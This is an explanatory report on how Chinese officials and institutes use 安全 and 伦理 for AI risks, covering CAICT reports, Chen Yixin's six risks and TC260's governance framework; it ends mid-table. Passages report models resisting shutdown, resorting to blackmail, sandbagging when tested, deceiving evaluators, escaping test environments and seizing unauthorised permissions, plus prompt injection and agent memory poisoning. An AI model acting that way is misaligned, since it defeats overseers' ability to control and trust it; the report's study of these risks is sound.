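# 安全 (safety and security) and 伦理 (ethics) in Chinese AI debate, and whether they divide researchers into separate communities

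## The two Chinese words and the four tests for separate communities

The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) means both "safety" and "security", and 伦理 (lunli) means "ethics". Chinese officials, engineers and scholars use these two words for almost everything that can go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI), such as a chatbot that gives a politically unacceptable answer, an algorithm that discriminates, a leaked database, or a model that helps someone build a weapon. English-speaking researchers have tended to sort the same problems into two fields, "AI safety" and "AI ethics", and some people in each field see the other as a competitor for money and attention.

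Chinese researchers do not necessarily divide in the same way. Some worry about frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable systems, such as large cyberattacks or a loss of human control. Others work on present harms such as discrimination, invasions of privacy and pressure on workers. Vocabulary cannot show whether these are two communities or whether they are rivals, because hostile groups can use the same word and colleagues can use different ones.

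Five official bodies turn up again and again in Chinese documents on either subject:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and registers public generative AI services before launch (备案, "filing"); Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) leads on ethics review for AI.
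- The Ministry of Science and Technology has an expert committee on AI governance, which issued a set of ethical norms in 2021.
- TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, writes standards under the CAC's guidance and, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under MIIT that publishes white papers on AI policy.

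### 安全

Engineers who write in English distinguish safety from security. A safety engineer asks whether a system will harm people or property through a fault, a design limit or a foreseeable mistake by its user. A security engineer asks whether somebody will attack the system, misuse it or get in without permission. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("this 安全 is not that 安全"), borrows a shorthand from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety is about the system harming its environment and security is about the environment harming the system.

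Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, uses the example of a self-driving car to show the problem with having one word for both safety and security. The car's makers claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified, but an attacker gets past the signature check on software updates and alters a threshold in the perception system. A security flaw has then invalidated a safety claim. If the review papers describe this only as a "安全 problem", the reviewers may go back over the hazard list and never ask for an analysis of possible attackers. The usual Chinese translation also does not show the difference the British government marked when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

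Zhao thinks Chinese researchers know the difference between safety and security but lack an easy, consistent way to write it, so each author has to establish it again through context. He proposes using 安保 (anbao), a word from guarding and diplomatic protection, for "security", and would leave the names of existing laws and standards unchanged. This is one scholar's proposal, and he accepts that it will die out if nobody finds it useful.

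Official practice, by contrast, uses 安全 for both safety and security. On the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), 安全 appears in the title, where the English is "Safety", and in the committee's name, where the English is "Cybersecurity". In the sample of Chinese policy texts in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), 安全 occurs 196 times, against 371 for "artificial intelligence", and ranks first for its links to other terms. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, writes "safety/security" where the context leaves the sense open. Keeping the Chinese word avoids having to choose between the two translations.

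Chinese writers usually narrow the word by attaching another to it. Six compounds matter most for AI:

- National 安全 (国家安全). Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, as reported in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.
- Political 安全 (政治安全), the protection of Party rule. For China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), a researcher put a question about Taiwan's democratisation, taken from a set of sample test questions for Chinese chatbots, to a model from the company Zhipu. The model replied that there was no such process, which is the answer the test rewards.
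- Network 安全 (网络安全), the usual word for cybersecurity. CAICT's examples, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of its white paper on AI 安全, include backdoors and weaknesses in the software frameworks that developers use to train models.
- Data 安全 (数据安全). In the same white paper CAICT lists tampering, leaks of private data and bias in training data.
- Content 安全 (内容安全). A draft national standard for chatbots, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, is mainly a set of rules against objectionable output. The translators' examples run from pornography and defamation to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.
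- Production 安全 (安全生产), the prevention of accidents at work. Zhao mentions a cyberattack that makes an industrial control system misfire. The data centre of the emergency-management ministry, which oversees workplace accidents, helped to draft TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a guide to 安全 in the use of AI, though that is only a hint that factory accidents were on the drafters' minds.

The entry for data puts biased training data under 安全, where an English-speaking reader would expect to find it under ethics. CAICT went further in the same white paper and put mass unemployment caused by automation under "societal 安全". So at least one influential institute was already placing fairness and labour inside 安全 in a text that reached English readers in early 2019. This shows how CAICT sorts topics, but not who studies them or whether those people talk to each other.

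CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) treats AI 安全 as a distinct concept from the older network and data 安全. It gives four reasons: AI risks come in more varied forms, defences are still experimental, testing is harder, and existing management rules fit badly.

### 伦理

伦理 joins a character for human relationships to one for principle. In policy it usually appears as 科技伦理 (keji lunli), "science and technology ethics", which covers medical and life-science research as well as AI and has its own review rules. Under those rules, committees inside universities, institutes and companies review projects. These committees resemble hospital research ethics boards, and they give 伦理 an administrative sense that "AI ethics" mostly lacks in English.

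It also covers more than the English label suggests. One of the six norms that the science ministry's expert committee issued in 2021 was to "ensure that AI is always under human control", which, as Sheehan notes, is a central concern of AI safety researchers abroad. In July 2026 an institute for 科技伦理 at Fudan University in Shanghai published a report on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has "risk" and "ethical responses" side by side in its title.

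Officials treat ethics partly as a kind of 安全 risk and partly as a tool for achieving 安全. TC260 listed an ethical domain among the risks in the first version of its framework, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners. Sheehan and Singer found research ethics in biology and genetics among the risks in the second version. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun named ethics, alongside laws and policies, as a means of keeping AI "safe, reliable and controllable", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Knowing that a Chinese scholar works on 伦理 is therefore less informative about her subject than knowing that an American scholar works on AI ethics.

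### The split in the United States and Britain

"AI safety" in English grew out of worry about machines more capable than people. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned the worry into engineering problems. Two of these are reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors. Researchers in "AI ethics" start from systems already in use and ask whether an algorithm treats one group worse than another, who is responsible for the harm, and whether the people affected can find out how a decision was made. They often blame the institution that uses the system as much as the code. Ethics researchers complain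 that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people suffering harm now, while safety researchers complain that calls for justice are too vague to build into a model. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, describe "two dominant yet divisive camps", but about nine in ten of the 93 researchers they surveyed lived in North America or Europe, so their description is of the Western field.

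The quarrel became public in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. It warned of "loss of control of our civilization" and cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote that paper, replied on 31 March through Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, and noted that they had made them first. But they accused the signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype" in the service of longtermism, the view that the far future should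 weigh heavily in present choices, and of ignoring exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power. Mitchell added, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

### The four tests

Four signs would show that Chinese researchers form two separate and rival communities: separate institutions, separate people, separate literatures, and open antagonism.

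Institutions are the easiest to check. English-language ethics research has two conferences of its own, FAccT and AIES, both dating from 2018. Safety research has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had to assemble their sample of safety papers from an earlier dataset and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. In China, it would be evidence of separation if one centre or funder supported work on loss of control (失控) but not on discrimination, and another did the reverse. A university institute or company committee that handled both would be evidence against it. Names are a poor guide, as the Fudan report shows. Government documents are too, because TC260 has the mandate to put every risk on one list, and the specialists behind the entry on weapons may never have met those behind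 the entry on jobs.

The evidence about people comes from their careers, co-authors and signatures. Researchers who stay with one subject and write only with others who do the same would count as evidence of separate communities. Roytburg and Miller report this kind of separation at the big international conferences, where 83.1% of co-author ties are between people in the same camp. Ordinary researchers who move between the subjects would count as evidence against separation. A few famous professors who sit on committees for both subjects would not be enough, because a handful of well-connected people can make two communities look like one. In Roytburg and Miller's network, 5% of the papers supply more than 85% of the links between the camps.

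If the literatures were separate, papers on frontier risk and papers on present harms would appear in different places, cite different work and test models on different benchmarks. A benchmark that scored bias and weapons knowledge together, and that both groups used, would be evidence against separation. It is hard to decide which papers belong to which group. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), a second team reclassified 4,317 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had sorted, and agreed with them on 81.1% of the ethics papers but only 27.3% of the safety papers. The team put 31.0% of the safety papers in a separate class for reliability, which covers topics such as robustness and verification, and another 32.1% in general machine learning, because those papers use the vocabulary of safety in a different sense. The problem is worse in Chinese, because a search for 安全 returns malware detection and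 content filtering along with research on keeping advanced AI under control, so a count based on the keyword alone is close to worthless.

Open antagonism means that named people in one group publicly accuse the other of wasting attention or serving somebody's interests, as happened in March 2023. Chinese ethicists calling 失控 (loss of control) a distraction, or safety researchers dismissing fairness work as useless, would be evidence of it. Joint statements and shared projects would be evidence against it. Silence would be only weak evidence against it, because scholars who advise the government have reasons to keep disagreements out of print.

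Evidence about institutions, people and literatures can show whether two fields are separate, but not whether they are rivals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways two fields can relate: confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and deliberate bridging. Among their 3,555 papers, 95.4% fell under disengagement and only 32 were confrontational. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the language model that scored the papers gave its lowest mark for engagement to any paper that never mentions the other field, so the total mixes refusal with ordinary specialisation. Research papers are also a poor source of evidence about hostility, and neither the pause letter nor the reply to it was a research paper. Still, the result fits the pattern in most sciences, where heart surgeons and epidemiologists, for example, seldom write together but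 have no quarrel. Rivalry without separation is also possible. In 2023 the two sides fought even though they wanted some of the same rules and one had cited the other's work.

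## How party leaders, ministers and state institutes use 安全

### The overall national security outlook

Xi Jinping set out the "overall national security outlook" (总体国家安全观) in 2014. It divides national 安全 into fields that each have their own 安全, including politics, territory, the military, the economy, culture, society, technology and information. AI was not one of the fields in 2014, but it was easy to add. An official who wants ministries to take a problem seriously can attach 安全 to the name of its field.

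The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires work on network 安全 to follow the Party's leadership and carry out the outlook, as the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explains in *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障* (2026). Legislators also added the law's first article on AI, in which they promise support for basic research and key technologies and call for better ethical norms, closer monitoring of risks and new methods of 安全 oversight. The law therefore covers 伦理 too, but lists it beside 安全 oversight rather than as a kind of it.

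Officials usually weigh 安全 against 发展 (development), not against 伦理. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a foreign policy statement that Xi put forward, the government asks all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". At a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, Li Mingzheng, a vice-minister of justice, also said the two should advance together. According to China Daily (2025), officials there wanted legal red lines, ethics guidelines and technical standards to make AI "safe, reliable, and controllable".

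Ethics is therefore on the same side as 安全 in official speech. Advocates of stricter ethics rules and advocates of stricter 安全 rules face the same opponents, who think that rules slow growth. The two groups so have less reason to attack each other than their American counterparts had in 2023, though research groups can still compete for the same grants.

### The 2018 Politburo session and CAICT's white paper

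The Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, held a study session on AI in October 2018. Xi told officials to assess and guard against AI's "potential risks" in order to protect the people's interests and national 安全. This instruction did not specify a particular risk. He separately called for several disciplines to research ethics, along with legal and social problems. *People's Daily* still quoted the instruction on risks in June 2026, in *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展*, an essay that treats AI as a key variable for national security.

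CAICT's list is much longer. Its white paper, which DigiChina translated in February 2019, sorts AI's 安全 risks into six kinds: network, data, algorithm, information, societal and national. Besides the biased data and mass unemployment already mentioned, they include algorithms that nobody can explain, harmful content, and dangers to the armed forces and the political system.

CAICT also uses 安全 for things the state does with AI. Its "security applications" include intrusion detection, control of financial risk, "information censorship" and "public opinion monitoring". An English-speaking ethicist would probably count the last two as harms.

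The white paper's introduction presents the period from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in 1942 to the Asilomar principles of 2017, a set of guidelines for AI research, as one long effort to make AI "more secure and ethical". Its list of risks includes the damage that unemployment might do to ethics. The recommendations discuss ethics at greatest length. CAICT wants new ethics institutes and norms that bind designers and developers, and hopes these will keep AI consistent with human values, prevent an arms race between countries and spread the wealth that AI creates.

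CAICT treated job losses as a matter of 安全 and the task of keeping AI consistent with human values as a matter of ethics. English-speaking researchers call that task alignment, and most would put it at the centre of AI safety, so this is nearly the reverse of the English arrangement. To prevent "graduation into unemployment", CAICT recommended that universities and vocational schools cut or abolish places in subjects that machines could take over.

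### From the Global AI Governance Initiative to the April 2025 session

The Chinese text of the 2023 initiative uses 安全 in several senses, which the English version obscures. It calls on countries to share a 安全观, a view of security between states, and to keep improving the 安全性 of AI technology, along with its reliability, controllability and fairness. It also says that anyone developing AI must protect 社会安全, the security of society. The passage on technology is the most interesting here because it puts controllability and fairness in a single list of qualities that a good system should have.

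In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee that set its programme of reforms, called for an "AI 安全 oversight system" (人工智能安全监管制度). Few Chinese texts on AI carry more authority, but the phrase does not list any risks or mention ethics. It could refer to the politics of a chatbot's answers, the safety of a factory robot or a model that its makers can no longer stop.

CAICT supplied a reading that December. In *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) it took the phrase as a sign that China meant to deal with AI's 安全 risks systematically while balancing them against development. It divided the risks into inherent 安全, meaning faults in data, models, software and hardware, and derivative 安全, meaning what happens once people use the system. (TC260's framework has a class for risks in application as well.) CAICT then sorted the derivative risks by who suffers:

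- For individuals and organisations, they include leaks of private data, breaches of intellectual property and fraud. CAICT's example is a deepfake swindle in Hong Kong that cost its victim HK$200 million.
- For the state and society, they include threats to political 安全 and the loss of jobs.
- For humanity as a whole, they include the energy that training consumes and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

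CAICT gives ethics half a sentence in this scheme, saying that misuse by individuals and organisations may also bring "ethical risks", without explaining what they are. It later mentions ethics as a management tool, observing that many technology companies have set up ethics committees.

CAICT also cites foreign work on frontier risk, including an article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks, whose writers include three winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. It takes from the article that risks can worsen one another, and that advanced AI could increase social injustice, destabilise societies, and automate war and crime. American critics of the 2023 pause letter complained that talk of extreme risk draws attention away from injustice, but injustice is one of the main examples CAICT took from this article on extreme risk.

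The Politburo returned to AI in April 2025. Xi warned the session that AI brings unprecedented risks and challenges, but also unprecedented opportunities. He said the government should quickly draw up laws, rules for application and ethical guidelines. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), he wanted AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

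Chinese officials often use "fair" to talk about countries. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, spoke in September 2026 of a "fair and open international AI rules system" while attacking technological barriers. So the word is weak evidence that anyone at the session was thinking of AI ethics topics such as discrimination by algorithms.

Commentators were more specific about the new risks. Zhang Xin's opinion piece *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, on the website of the Party-run newspaper *Global Times*, begins from Xi's warning and lists algorithmic bias, misuse of data, leaks of private information, deepfakes, shocks to employment, ethical failures and loss of control. This single list covers most of what both American camps study. Zhang writes that these risks could disturb the economy and society and might even threaten national security.

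### CAICT's report of January 2026

CAICT's report of January 2026 discusses loss of control much more fully. It classes it under inherent 安全, with hallucination (confident false statements) and poisoned training data. The first concern it lists is that large models acquire abilities their makers can neither predict nor precisely limit. It then cites experiments. Palisade Research, an American safety group, found that OpenAI's o3 model avoided shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, even after an explicit instruction to allow it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of a test in which it faced shutdown. Other researchers found that some strong reasoning models behave better when they detect a test.

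A few pages later CAICT discusses derivative 安全, which covers subjects an English-speaking reader would expect from an ethics institute, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, hiring software that rejects older applicants, and the large-scale spread of false information.

Most of the evidence for the worst harms in both parts is foreign. The models that resisted shutdown were American. CAICT illustrates emotional dependence with the lawsuit that the parents of a dead sixteen-year-old brought against OpenAI, and discrimination with the age-bias case against Workday, an American maker of personnel software. For false information it uses a Chinese example: the news app Toutiao blocked more than 930,000 low-quality AI items in 2024. It later describes Chinese banks adjusting the weights in their risk models so that different groups face balanced standards. CAICT may have been tactful about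 Chinese employers and lenders, or it may have used cases that were already in court and easy to document. It treats bias as a 安全 problem, but this does not show that anyone at CAICT investigates bias in Chinese systems.

CAICT uses 伦理 for risks at both ends of the scale. It gives job replacement and emotional dependence as examples of ethical challenges, and says industry cannot manage them alone. In its closing pages it imagines AI that exceeds human intelligence and perhaps becomes self-aware, and expects that drawing "ethical boundaries" will be one of the hard tasks. Shortly before it calls job replacement an ethical challenge, it gives AI replacing workers and AI used for biological and chemical weapons as examples of 安全 incidents whose probability is hard to calculate.

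CAICT cares about 安全 mainly because it wants Chinese industry to adopt AI. It argues that governments everywhere have shifted their attention from grand risks to concrete ones that hold up industry, and that unsolved 安全 problems now hold back the technology's benefits. It sees the 2025 Paris summit's change of title from "safety" to "action" and Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as part of this shift. An institute under the industry ministry might be expected to take this view. Its pages on AI systems resisting shutdown fit poorly with the argument, since that problem has not yet kept factories from buying AI.

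### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen heads the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险：系统影响政治安全环境*, his article came out on 13 September 2026 on the WeChat account of the magazine *中国网信*. The CAC publishes that magazine, so he was writing for readers in internet regulation. The summary above Caixin's report of the article links AI governance to a goal of the current five-year plan, modernising the national security system.

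The finance site JRJ carried a long extract with all six risks:

1. **Political 安全.** "Hostile forces" use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply. Chen counts more than 500 million users of AI products in China by June 2026.
2. **Cyberattack.** Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it faster to find weaknesses and turn them into weapons, which endangers China's critical infrastructure.
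3. **Theft and leaks of secrets.** Foreign spies use AI to gather state data, trade secrets and citizens' private information. Chinese users also send sensitive material abroad through foreign AI products, and some popular open-source agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) let outsiders take over a device.
4. **Technological monopoly.** Certain countries, which Chen leaves unnamed, use export controls, sanctions lists and closed systems to hold others back.
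5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned data may magnify prejudices that society already has. Misuse of personal information may destroy users' trust, and automated decisions make it hard to assign responsibility. Laws, ethical principles and governance mechanisms keep falling behind.
6. **War.** AI has moved from a supporting part on the battlefield to a key one, and Chen cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

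An English-speaking ethics researcher would recognise nearly everything Chen lists under social governance, including bias, privacy, accountability and weak norms, but would differ from him on who is harmed. The researcher would start with the applicant the software rejected, while Chen starts with "social governance and public order". In this passage, misuse of personal data matters because users may lose trust. Poisoned data, one of his two sources of bias, is also a term from research on attacks. His list would only loosely cover a biased lending model that nobody has tampered with or complained about.

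Chen's list mentions ethical principles as something AI has outpaced. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) translates the passage as AI "outpacing existing laws, ethical standards and governance mechanisms". UDN's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」* reports his remedies under seven headings, none of which is ethics: the Party's leadership over the internet and data, the inclusion of AI 安全 in security work in other important fields, a platform that monitors risks and issues warnings, technological innovation, law, public mobilisation and international cooperation. This suggests that lagging ethical principles do not worry him greatly, though the new laws he wants on developing and using AI might include some ethical rules.

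The six risks include bias but not loss of control. Chen gives prominence to one frontier risk, the large cyberattack, but in each of his examples a hostile or careless person is using the AI. That fits the work of his ministry, which catches spies. This list, at least, does not fit a division in which the security services take up runaway AI and philosophers take up bias.

CAC officials emphasised different things. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, named five 安全 risks in AI at a press conference for the national cybersecurity week. The keywords attached to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) include both 失控 (loss of control) and 伦理. This is thin evidence, since a keyword shows only that a subject came up, but it suggests that the regulator's account of AI risk covered both within a fortnight of Chen's.

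### What official language can show

These texts are good evidence of what leaders and institutes put first and how they classify problems. Chen begins with political 安全, while CAICT begins with faults in data and models. CAICT classified bias as a data problem in its early white paper and as a harm to groups of people in its 2026 report, and Chen classifies it as a problem of public order. These differences don't imply any change among the researchers who study bias.

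Leaders also still distinguish 伦理 from 安全. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Xi asked how people should live with machines that think, how to guarantee 安全 when algorithms take part in decisions, and how governance can keep up when technology challenges 伦理. A *People's Daily* columnist later opened an essay on cybersecurity with these questions. The paper's overseas edition had already devoted a page to the ethics question, in a series on Xi's questions. In part of it, a reporter worried about students who let AI do their thinking, a topic far from the hostile forces and critical infrastructure discussed under 安全. The paper's editors evidently still treat the two words as covering different subjects.

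Official language is poor evidence of who works with whom, because a minister can mention two subjects together even if the people who study them have no contact. The nearest thing to evidence is the acknowledgements at the front of CAICT's January 2026 report, which list the China University of Political Science and Law, the Institute of Law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Tongji University, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, a bank, two telephone companies and a coal research institute. Lawyers and engineers helped with one report that covers both hiring discrimination and models that resist shutdown. But CAICT does not record who advised on which part, so two separate communities could have contributed without meeting, if the lawyers read only the pages on discrimination and the engineers only those on shutdown.

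## The AI Safety Governance Framework and its single list of risks

CAICT and Chen Yixin drew up lists of AI risks that suited their own institutions. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has tried to put every risk into one document, the AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架). The framework sorts the risks into classes and recommends measures against each. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024 and has moved some risks between classes. Comparing the versions shows how its treatment of bias, privacy, political content, job losses and loss of control has changed, and what it has counted as ethics.

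### Three versions in three years

TC260 released the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024, and describes it in the introduction as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, both during the annual national cybersecurity week.

The government worked on version 2.0 with professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies, according to Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), an article in the official newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The CAC guided the work on version 3.0. Xinhua names two of the bodies that helped, a cyberspace research institute and the CAC's own data and technology support centre. Neither specialises in ethics, but they are only two of the 26 research institutes, universities and companies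 counted in *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a commentary published by the South Korean news site OhmyNews.

Companies do not have to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, who teaches at the AI law institute of the China University of Political Science and Law, told China Central Television that version 3.0 is "not mandatory" but serves as a benchmark, and that regulators may use it when they oversee AI products. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) carries the interview in English. According to the OhmyNews commentary, TC260's framework leads to national standards, then to rules for each industry, and then to the way a company grades its own systems. Sheehan and Singer likewise call version 2.0 a "standards roadmap".

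Existing law already covered some of the listed risks. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a law firm's summary of version 1.0, notes that much industrial data may count as "important data", which cannot leave China without government approval. Without that approval, a developer training on such data would have to keep the servers in China, regardless of the framework's legal status. There seems to be no comparable legal duty for the 2024 item on AI seizing control from humans.

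In version 1.0, TC260 paired risks with measures almost one to one. One chapter describes the risks, and the next gives technical measures for each group of risks. For example, TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the expertise needed to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and tells developers to keep sensitive data on those subjects out of training and to get better at tracing the end use of their systems. A further chapter divides management measures among research institutions, companies, users, government agencies, industry associations and social organisations.

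Pairing risks with countermeasures works less well for social harms. In 2024, TC260 grouped discrimination, job loss and power-seeking AI under "ethical risks", and the first measure it offered against them was to filter training data and verify outputs. This could reduce discrimination, but it would not help someone whose occupation had disappeared, and it would do little to stop an AI system that was trying to gain power.

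### The principles and classes of version 3.0

TC260 opens version 3.0 with a warning that AI has begun to improve itself, and asks whether the speed and direction of the technology will outrun human foresight and control. It also calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and proposes research on internationally agreed criteria for catastrophic risks. Five principles follow:

1. Regulators should be inclusive and prudent. They should leave room for error in new technology, for example through a "sandbox", a trial under controlled conditions, but act promptly against serious risks. In version 1.0 these were risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 adds human survival and development.
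2. Governance should follow risk and adapt quickly. Regulators should grade risks and match their response to the grade.
3. Technical and management measures should work together, and developers, service providers and users should each have defined responsibilities.
4. Countries should cooperate. TC260 gives a leading part to the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed in 2025.
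5. AI should be trustworthy in use and should not escape control. TC260 wants laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always stays under human control.

The fifth principle dates from version 2.0. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the core aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. According to China Daily (2025), he called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance and named national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity as the things to protect. None of the five principles mentions 伦理.

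Inherent risks (内生) come from faults or weak points in the technology. TC260 divides them into risks from models, algorithms, data, and computing facilities. Model risks include hallucination, malicious instructions hidden in a user's input, and safety training that does not take hold. TC260 criticises closed models because their makers set the safety rules alone and outsiders can hardly audit them, and open models because other people can strip the safeguards and the makers cannot repair every copy.

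The last risk listed for models is behaviour their developers did not expect. A model may obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide what it can do, or refuse a user's instructions. In a boxed note, TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of an isolated environment and into real systems to raise a test score.

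The same class contains discriminatory algorithms, outputs that nobody can explain, badly labelled training data and leaks of personal information. The framework groups a biased algorithm with a model that resists shutdown because the fault in both cases lies in the technology, regardless of who is harmed. The class also includes the possibility that "certain countries" will use export controls to cut off chips, software and tools. TC260 has listed this risk as inherent since 2024, although a foreign government's trade policy is not a flaw in a model. The OhmyNews commentary calls the export-control clause the one most worth noticing.

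Application risks (应用) arise when people misuse AI, or when it goes wrong in use. Version 3.0 begins this class with agents, and lists four kinds of failure:

- An agent has the wrong identity or too many permissions.
- It misunderstands its task, or an attacker changes its goal.
- Somebody has tampered with a tool that it uses.
- Its stored memory is false, polluted or stolen.

TC260 then lists the risks of robots and other "embodied" AI, which may misread their surroundings, injure someone, or set off a chain of failures in a group of machines. For close contact between people and robots, it lists emotional dependence, manipulation, unclear responsibility and missing ethical norms, so ethics comes up here as well as in the discussion of society at large.

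The next risk is cyberattack. TC260 writes that AI lets unskilled attackers give orders in ordinary language, and that defences built on fixed rules cannot keep up. It also warns that an agent with a legitimate goal may decide by itself to attack another system. Wen explained the new emphasis by saying that people in the internet era projected real-world activities into cyberspace, but now what agents do in cyberspace affects the real world.

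TC260 defines derivative risks (衍生, which the English text translates as both "derivative" and "secondary") as the technology's wider effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethical norms, and possibly AI's escape from human control. The OhmyNews commentary lists several items that it says American documents lack, and three of them would fit this category: damage to cultural diversity, the gap between people and regions that have good AI and those that don't, and the strain on carbon targets.

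### Grades, agents and trustworthy AI

TC260 began to grade risks in version 2.0. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note by a European project that follows Chinese standards, counts grading and the finer classification as the two biggest changes from version 1.0. In version 3.0 the grade depends on where people use the system, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. An appendix sets out five levels, and the OhmyNews commentary reports that each industry is to write its own detailed rules. The same model could then get a low grade in a chatbot that recommends shoes and a much higher one in a hospital. Grading by setting suits harms that depend on who is affected, such as discrimination in lending. It suits loss of control less well, because a model that can break out of a test environment is dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it. Including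 intelligence in the grade partly addresses this problem.

The longest appendix covers managing agents, which OhmyNews compares to a personnel system that runs from hiring to departure. A company should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, and a human should approve high-risk operations. When the company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and end any processes still running. These precautions are meant to prevent cases like one in Mondaq's legal guide to agents, *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理* (2026), in which a customer-service agent that should only look up orders issues refunds because its owner gave it access to too many tools. The precautions come from ordinary computer security, where administrators limit human users' rights in much the same way. They would also help with loss of control, since an agent with few permissions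 can do less damage if it ignores its instructions.

The last appendix sets out TC260's basic principles for trustworthy AI. According to OhmyNews, these include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides, which concern relations between states, particularly the contest with the United States. An English-speaking reader might instead expect "trustworthy" to mean fair, transparent and accountable.

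### Five risks across the three versions

The table tracks five risks through the framework. The quoted wording for 2024 is from TC260's English text. The 2026 wording is from its Chinese text, except for the mentions of ideological security and cognitive warfare, which come from OhmyNews. The 2025 column draws on Wen's account and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Geopolitechs attributes its three classes to version 1.0, but this must be a mistake. The 2024 text has only two classes, as China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) also found, and it does not mention electricity use, which is one of Geopolitechs' examples. The description fits version 2.0.

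| Risk | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) | Entry or move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Inherent: "bias and discrimination". Application, under ethical risks: "social discrimination and prejudice" | Inherent: biased training data that leads to discriminatory output | Inherent: algorithmic bias and discrimination (算法偏见、歧视) | Present from the start, and inherent throughout |
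| Privacy | Inherent: "illegal collection and use of data", "data leakage". Application: "privacy leakage" in generated content | Inherent: leaks of personal data | Inherent: improper handling of data, and false statements about individuals | Present from the start; the item on false statements came after 1.0 |
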